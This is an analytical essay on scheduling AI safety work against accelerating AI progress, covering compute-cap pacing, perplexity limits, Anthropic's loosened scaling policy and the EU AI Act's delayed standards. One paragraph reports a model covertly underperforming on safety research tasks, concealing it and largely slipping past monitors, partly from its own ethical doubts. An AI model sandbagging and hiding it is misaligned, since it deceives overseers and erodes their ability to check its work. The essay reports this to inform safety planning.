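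Research itself involves waiting for experiments. One economic formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* implies that, if the number of chips stayed the same, this wait would keep even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs from making AI software progress more than about 30 times as fast. Safety research that depends on large experiments presumably has a similar limit, though nobody has established what it is.

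The same AIs also bring the deadline closer. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its earlier pace, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

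Suppose a dangerous capability was 36 months away at the old pace, and the 36-month chain above was exactly on time. If AI doubles the speed of both capability research and safety research, the deadline moves to month 18, but the chain still takes 30 months and finishes a year late. It would be about five and a half months late at the bottom of METR's range and 16 months late at the top. A chain can keep up with an accelerating deadline only if it consists entirely of research, or if safety work gets far more of the AI labour than capability work does. Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic meets the second condition. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company did not let METR assess how it divided its computing power between safety and capability work.

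### How good AI safety researchers are

The best evidence that AI can do this work is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026). AI agents at Anthropic tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, and succeeded with all ten. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

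Each failure had a score, so an agent could try a method, see whether the score improved and try again. Parts of the interpretability chain allow the same process. AuditBench, for example, scores tools by whether they find planted flaws, and AI agents could probably improve such tools quickly. Nobody has a score for the chain's slowest step, which is establishing that an auditor has missed nothing important in a frontier model.

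Without a score, someone has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can do this by asking them to choose the better of two safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% on most sets of 92, so the model did only slightly better than chance. Newer models did not improve on this in a November rerun by Sarah Wang, where two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

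People would therefore still have to choose the direction of the research, and their time could become the bottleneck. If AIs wrote 1,000 proposals a week and an expert needed two hours to assess each, the assessments would take 50 people working full time. *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about what will work. Its results are therefore stronger evidence that people will need to stay involved than that the AIs' ideas are bad.

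A model may also do the work badly on purpose. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items on coding tasks when testers described them as capabilities research, but about 10% on matched tasks described as safety research. The model didn't tell anyone that it was doing less, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

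The lost output would barely affect a schedule. If AIs were 6.25 times as fast as people instead of ten times, the 36-month chain would take 25.9 months instead of 25.2. The concealment matters much more, because a planner could mark a step as finished when the model had quietly left part of it undone. So someone has to check the AI's work independently, at human speed.

If AIs can nonetheless do useful safety research, a company could shorten the research by giving them more chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that takes those chips from its customers, mostly at the beginning, and leaves the pace of capability research unchanged. In the model, this lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also cuts capability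 research.

These results depend on how readily computing power turns into knowledge about safety. Gan's model has a formula for that, but the experiments with Astra and *TASTE* suggest that people's ability to direct and check the work could limit progress first. Even in the model, a risk that starts at 75% stays above 50%.

### Delaying the deadline with a cap on research

Pacing gives every chain more time, including those that depend mostly on physical construction, such as pouring concrete and installing electrical transformers. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published a detailed proposal for pacing, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Auditors would first verify how companies use their computing power, through the disclosures Lifland had described. Companies would then move most of the computing power they use for capability research to other work.

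In the example company, the change cuts capability research from 66% of computing power to 20%. Serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and research that does not advance capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. Larsen and Dean count computing power as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety.

They estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. Some rough arithmetic gives a similar answer. Going from 66% to 15% cuts the computing power for capability research by a factor of 4.4, which means fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers at work. Suppose the pace of research varies with the square root of the computing power for experiments. Suppose it also varies with the fourth root of the number of AI researchers, because each extra one working in parallel adds less.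 The pace then falls by a factor of:

4.4^½ × 4.4^¼ ≈ 3

Work that would have taken six months takes 18, so an explosion due in mid-2027 arrives in mid-2028. The two exponents are assumptions, and the calculation omits factors such as human researchers and growth in the number of chips, but it shows why the start date matters so much. If companies began the cap three months late, only three months of work would remain to slow down, and the delay would be six months instead of a year.

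The mid-2027 date is close to what the group expects. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. At that stage, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

The estimate also assumes that the cap remains effective. Because it limits only the share of computing power used for capability research, a company that doubled its chips could do as much of that research at 15% as it could previously have done at 30%. Companies could also misclassify research or rent chips elsewhere. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on the proposal's website, argues that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's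 total computing power, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%.

Other kinds of pacing seem to gain less time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) models some that Dario Amodei proposed or adopted at the end of November, including a waiting period after a company develops a new model, during which it may not use the model for AI research.

| Measure | Modelled delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Modelled delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
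|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities generally | No separate figure |

The first two rows assume that companies apply the rule to every model throughout the acceleration. The figure in the last row is so small presumably because research continues during the six weeks, and the postponed run then starts with better methods. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a waiting period has more effect later, when AIs do most of the work. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would therefore combine the two if politics allowed.

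Larsen and Dean call a year's delay "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. Lifland's reason is that researchers will need many years, even with AI help, to know with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so other countries would have to slow down too. The group therefore wants governments to spend the year negotiating a longer-lasting arrangement, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

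The illustrative chains support this view. A deadline in mid-2028 is 18 months from December 2026, so interpretability would be 12 months late, verification 15 and secure facilities 18. Monitoring equipment for Plan A takes one to two years to develop, so it might barely be ready in time if a full-scale effort began immediately. The extra year would help far more for someone who thinks the deadline is two years away, because all three chains could then finish on time.

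Some delay may happen without any policy. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year of lead time, which would push a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Planners shouldn't count on this delay, since AIs that find better methods get more out of existing chips.

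### Pachocki's common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit that same November. It uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, testers note the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The log-perplexity of *N* tokens is:

−(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

A lower number means better prediction. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach about 0.68 to 0.7. With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step.

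Developers would agree not to go below a certain figure until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's chain of thought. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although they give competitors a clearer picture of its progress.

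A limit that stays in force until the monitoring works is attractive to a planner because it ties the deadline to the safeguard. A fixed one-year delay is long enough for a chain that is ten months late but not for one that is 14 months late. A limit tied to the milestone can't expire too early, provided that every developer obeys it and somebody can tell when the milestone has been reached.

Perplexity scores are hard to compare across companies because, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models predicted whole words equally well, but one used 1.8 tokens per word and the other 1.3, the first would score about 0.5 when the second scored 0.7. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third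 party could fix this fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same text.

Larsen and colleagues are more concerned about cheating and about progress outside pretraining. A company could cheat by training a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite however capable it was. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies can also improve a model after pretraining, and Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that this alone could produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal, and would support it more if it also restricted the discovery of new pretraining methods.

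The milestone could be the weakest part. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to rules that let a company proceed once auditors accept its argument that a model is safe. Nobody knows how to make such an argument convincing for a dangerous model, so auditors would have to rely on judgement under heavy pressure to approve. Pachocki's milestone is supposed to be concrete, which would help. But if companies cannot agree on what counts as a successor to reading the chain of thought, the limit will either last indefinitely or end when someone loses patience.

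### Objections to slowing down

Slowing AI also delays its benefits. The Institute for Progress (IFP) lists faster economic growth and new cures among the benefits that could be lost, and proposes slowing AI only after automated AI research crosses a threshold for severe risk. This avoids losing those benefits to a slowdown that turns out to be unnecessary. But the slow steps in the three chains take years, so companies and governments would have to start them well before anyone knew whether AI would cross the threshold.

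The time gained by a delay may also be lost once the delay ends. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a "blunder" to halt AI and later resume in a worse position, but is more sympathetic to adjusting the speed. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple models. In one, a company that pauses for a year resumes at its old rate and stays a year behind where it would have been. In the other, it catches up completely. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

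A cap on computing power carries this risk, because a company could switch all its chips back to capability research in a day. Larsen and colleagues reply that the catch-up is a net loss only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Their reply is convincing for a secure building, which remains after the cap ends, but less so for safety evidence about a particular model, which rapid catch-up could make obsolete in weeks.

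The most common objection to a pause concerns China. Amodei thinks a pause is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and would resume slowly if negotiations failed. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because the American models they could learn from or steal would be less capable.

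Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If a cap limited American companies to using 15% of theirs for capability research and Chinese companies used 66%, the American companies together would still use about twice as much. But if China ran all its chips as one project and four American companies split theirs equally, the Chinese project would have about twice as much for capability research as each American company at the same percentages. The cap is therefore much safer for the United States if its companies can share research in an emergency, or if export controls keep the ratio at nine to one.

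Carlsmith supports considerable effort to restrain AI but disagrees with people who want safety researchers to give up technical work and campaign almost entirely for a slowdown. The lead times in these chains are a reason to do both. If a cap moved the deadline back by a year and builders responded by ordering their transformers a year later, the secure data centre would still miss the deadline by as much as before.

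## Checking whether a plan is on schedule

A late transformer order can go unnoticed for months, because nothing on the building site looks different. A planner can catch such delays by repeating a short check every few months:

1. Calculate the latest start date of each chain and of every step in it.
2. Name a milestone for each step that somebody outside the team can observe.
3. Compare actual progress with planned progress, and work out a new finish date.
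4. Decide in advance what happens if AI reaches a gate before the condition for passing it is true.

Suppose the treaty in the earlier example has a deadline of December 2029, 36 months away. A backward pass from that date gives the latest date each step can start.

| Step | Latest start | Milestone that shows it is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Design the device | March 2027 | An independent red team has a working prototype |
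| Test it | March 2028 | The red team publishes its detection rate, including failures |
| Negotiate the text | March 2028 | Both governments publish the same text |
| Install the device | September 2028 | Inspectors find working devices at every declared site |
| Bring the treaty into operation | September 2029 | The governments settle a practice alarm under the treaty's rules |

These are the last safe dates, so a team that starts every step on them has no float. Spending and hiring are poor milestones because both can rise while the device still doesn't work. Research milestones need numbers too. For example, nobody can check Anthropic's 2027 interpretability target until someone specifies which problems count and how often the tools must find them.

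### A chain running at half speed

Suppose a 36-month chain has been under way for 12 months, and its milestones show only the progress planned for the first six. At that rate its total length will be:

planned length × (time spent ÷ progress made) = 36 × (12 ÷ 6) = 72 months

Whether this figure is believable depends on what caused the delay. If a permit arrived six months late and the team has worked at the planned speed since, the remaining 30 months of work should take 30 months, and the chain will finish at month 42. If the planners underestimated how hard the work is, they probably underestimated the later steps too, and 72 months is more realistic. To finish by month 36, the team would have to do 30 months of work in 24, working two and a half times as fast as it has so far. A manager who promises to catch up should be able to explain how the team will do that.

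Planners have to measure progress along each chain separately. Suppose that after a year the designers of the treaty's devices have done six months' worth of work and the diplomats have done the full 12. The device chain sets the date, and it is only half as far along as it should be. The combined figure of 18 out of 24 planned months, or 75%, understates the delay.

### When AI reaches a gate first

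If a model reaches a gate before the safeguard is ready, the people in charge can stop, continue in a restricted form, accept a weaker safeguard or ignore the gate. If they have not decided in advance, they will decide under pressure from customers and rivals. A useful rule therefore states what happens by default, who can override it and what they must publish if they do. The default matters most because it stays in force while people argue about what to do.

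The gate also needs a warning test that triggers early enough. If a safeguard takes nine months to install, a test that triggers three months before the dangerous capability arrives is six months too late.

### The EU's late standards

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, places duties on companies that supply or use "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants. For stand-alone high-risk systems, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies were relying on technical standards to tell them how to comply, but the standards ran late. *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says businesses were worried about the August date because there were not enough standards or technical guidelines.

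Lawmakers responded with a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delays the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI built into products start on 2 August 2028. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, says the delay is meant to give EU policymakers more time to produce the standards, tools and guidelines. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were originally due to start, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

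Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the standards as making it easier to turn legal requirements into concrete processes, so the dependency on them was soft. Companies could presumably have complied without the standards, with more expense and less certainty, but lawmakers preferred to wait.

The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would have tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards, according to Foxxe Labs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. The final law instead uses fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but apply even if the standards aren't ready. If a company needs a year with a finished standard before it can comply (an invented figure), the standards for stand-alone systems had to be ready by 2 December 2026, and any still unfinished are late.

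Much of the Act went ahead without the standards. ComplexDiscovery reported that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 remained in place, as did the start of full enforcement powers for the EU's AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also added new prohibited uses of AI. The late standards delayed the duties that relied on them, so people affected by stand-alone high-risk systems must wait 16 months longer for the protection those duties provide.

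### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Company safety frameworks use a different kind of gate, based on what a model can do. Anthropic (2023) published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which require stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could build more capable models sooner than it could put the required safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

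As an early warning, the policy's tests were supposed to trigger while a model was still slightly below the dangerous level, with a sixfold margin in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase so that a model could not cross the whole margin between tests. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, for example, the full margin would last only about nine months. That might be enough time to finish a software safeguard, but not to build a secure data centre.

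One of these gates held in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer show that its models posed a low enough risk of helping novices make biological or chemical weapons, and so activated the ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the RSP, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without the policy. Many departments had to cooperate, and the policy gave them a common requirement.

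Anthropic loosened other conditions as well. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define tests for each new level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, arguing that they added little to the risks ASL-3 was meant to address. Each change had a plausible reason, but a planner who checked only compliance with the current text would have missed that the requirements had loosened.

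The largest change came in February 2026. The table shows what successive versions said Anthropic would do if its safeguards were not ready.

| Version | If the safeguards were not ready |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training until they were |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Use interim measures that were equally protective; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of models at least as capable |
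| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay highly capable models if Anthropic had a clear lead, or if all its close competitors had strong safeguards that it had not yet matched; otherwise, explain publicly why the benefits justified the risks |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, but "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too |

The second row comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the third from the 2026 version, and the last from a later revision. Version 1.0 (2023) also had an exception that allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, and in a footnote to version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards.

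### Why Anthropic changed the condition

Karnofsky's main reason for changing the rule amounts to a calculation of the latest date the security work could start. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach capabilities that called for protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that protection in time unless Anthropic paused, possibly for years, or restricted its models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He did not think it was a good idea for Anthropic to slow down alone, so the company changed the rule.

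Anthropic (2026) also found it hard to tell when a model had reached a gate. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not show that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so a gate that depends on one will always rely on results from an older model. Anthropic had hoped that clear evidence of danger would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its uncertainty weakened the case.

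The old rule may also have discouraged honesty. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, explain that declaring a threshold crossed could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. They disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it to a commitment that the company would not keep. They still think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adopting the new reports that Anthropic offered in return.

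Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepts that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the rule later, but argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that on more than a dozen occasions Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies and that a new kind of framework was always likely to change a lot. This fairly describes Karnofsky's own aims, but the 2023 policy put its commitment to pause in bold type, and outsiders had good reason to take it literally.

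The test for reaching the gate has also kept changing. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, AI tools could speed up research dramatically without crossing the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to define in practice. In November, Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed it, which shows how much can depend on the wording.

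### Dated goals in place of a pause

The replacement for the old conditions includes a list of goals with deadlines, which is closer to an ordinary project schedule. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) logs each change publicly, so outsiders can do much of the check described above.

The results so far are mixed. Anthropic finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards more than two months before its target of 1 January 2027. It had decided in advance that the system must outperform the outside participants in its bug bounties. In 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and matched it once. Planners want milestones like this, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

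In May 2026 the company postponed the first phase of its research on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September, because it had assigned the staff to more general security improvements. By October it said it had broadly achieved the main parts, including a prototype of how its work would run under such security. But it had not concentrated on the matching physical controls, which the SL5 Task Force thinks companies must start first. Because these controls are the slowest part, a chart that marked the whole phase as finished would hide whether the plan was on schedule.

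The roadmap's dates also look tight against Anthropic's own forecast. The company thinks its AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the target for the general security improvements is 1 July 2027. If the early forecast is right, those improvements will arrive months after the AI can do this work. The goals are not binding, so missing one does not stop the company from training a more capable model. In October Anthropic retired a goal for checking that its models follow their published principles, saying it was reconsidering which alignment goals would be most useful.

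### An audit of the plan from 2024

Anthropic's policy was also one part of a larger three-step plan. *Have We Already Lost? Part 1*, an April 2026 LessWrong post by someone who helped write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, reconstructs that plan from memory. The second part of the post examines how the plan had gone.

| Step in the 2024 plan | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
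| Gain time, mainly through voluntary commitments to pause and government limits | Commitments had weakened, and the US administration opposed much of the policy work |
| Build AI that can do useful research, with good enough methods to align or control it | Practical alignment methods had done better than expected, but more ambitious research had mostly not paid off |
| Turn the AI's work into technical and policy solutions | The step that had received the least effort in 2024, when many people hoped to improvise |

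Faster AI progress also left less time than expected for a plan that already needed more. The author no longer thought anyone could rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028.

On a chart, the failure of the first step, a pause, should have delayed the others, but AI companies went ahead with the second step, building an AI that could do research. The pause was needed to leave enough time to use that AI well, not to build it, so the third step is the one most at risk. The 2024 plan had a fallback, in which a safety-minded company would get far enough ahead to use some of its lead to work on safety. The author now considers it more likely that Anthropic can get and keep a lead, and does not think the field has already lost.

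But the fallback relies heavily on the same company as the original route. The author thinks Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, so a mistake in its strategy would affect much of the remaining plan. One commenter called it an exaggeration to say that AI safety has no independent existence outside Anthropic, and another objected that the plan belonged to one group, not the whole field. The post is one participant's quick retrospective, and it is mainly useful for showing which step lacked a clear method from the start.

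### Whether the gates held

Both the EU and Anthropic changed their rules before those rules would have forced anyone to stop. An auditor looking only for violations would have found small lapses, such as Anthropic's late evaluations, but missed the rule changes. A planner therefore has to check compliance and also compare the current conditions with a saved copy of the original ones.

Anthropic's change was larger than the EU's. The EU only postponed its duties, while Anthropic replaced most of its commitment to pause with reports, goals and narrower promises, though it kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards. Where the company could meet a requirement, as with the ASL-3 classifiers, the requirement led to real work and stayed in force. Karnofsky also concludes that such requirements work best when they are ambitious but achievable. This is a problem for a transition plan, because the safeguards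 for the most dangerous models are also the hardest to build.

In each of the three cases, at least one later layer did not fail when an earlier step was late. Some layers went ahead, while others continued in a weaker form or with less time, as one would expect if the dependencies were soft. The cases are weak evidence about hard dependencies, such as containing an AI that is trying to escape, where weaker containment may give no protection.

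The cases are also too few and too similar to show how often gates hold. They attracted attention because something had gone wrong, and two of them involve Anthropic's policy. The EU's deadline was set by law, so lawmakers could vote to postpone it, which is impossible for a capability that a model already has. Anthropic had no assurance that its rivals would stop too, so its case is more relevant to unilateral promises than to a treaty under which everyone waits. In the Covid-19 vaccine programme, companies could not overrule the regulator, which suggests that a gate is stronger when someone other than the developer controls it.

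### Time to start a law

A government could control such gates, but it would need time to prepare. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer reported in December 2026, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

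If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Congress would have to pass it by July 2027 for them to be in force at the start of 2029, and this month for them to be in force by mid-2028, when the AI Futures Project expects an intelligence explosion even with a strict cap on research.

The 18 months could also run longer. The EU allowed 24 months between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, and now expects to need 40. A proportional overrun would extend 18 months to 30, so a law passed in January 2027 would take effect in July 2029. Officials could save some of that time by drafting tests and recruiting evaluators before Congress votes, but the work could be wasted if the bill fails.
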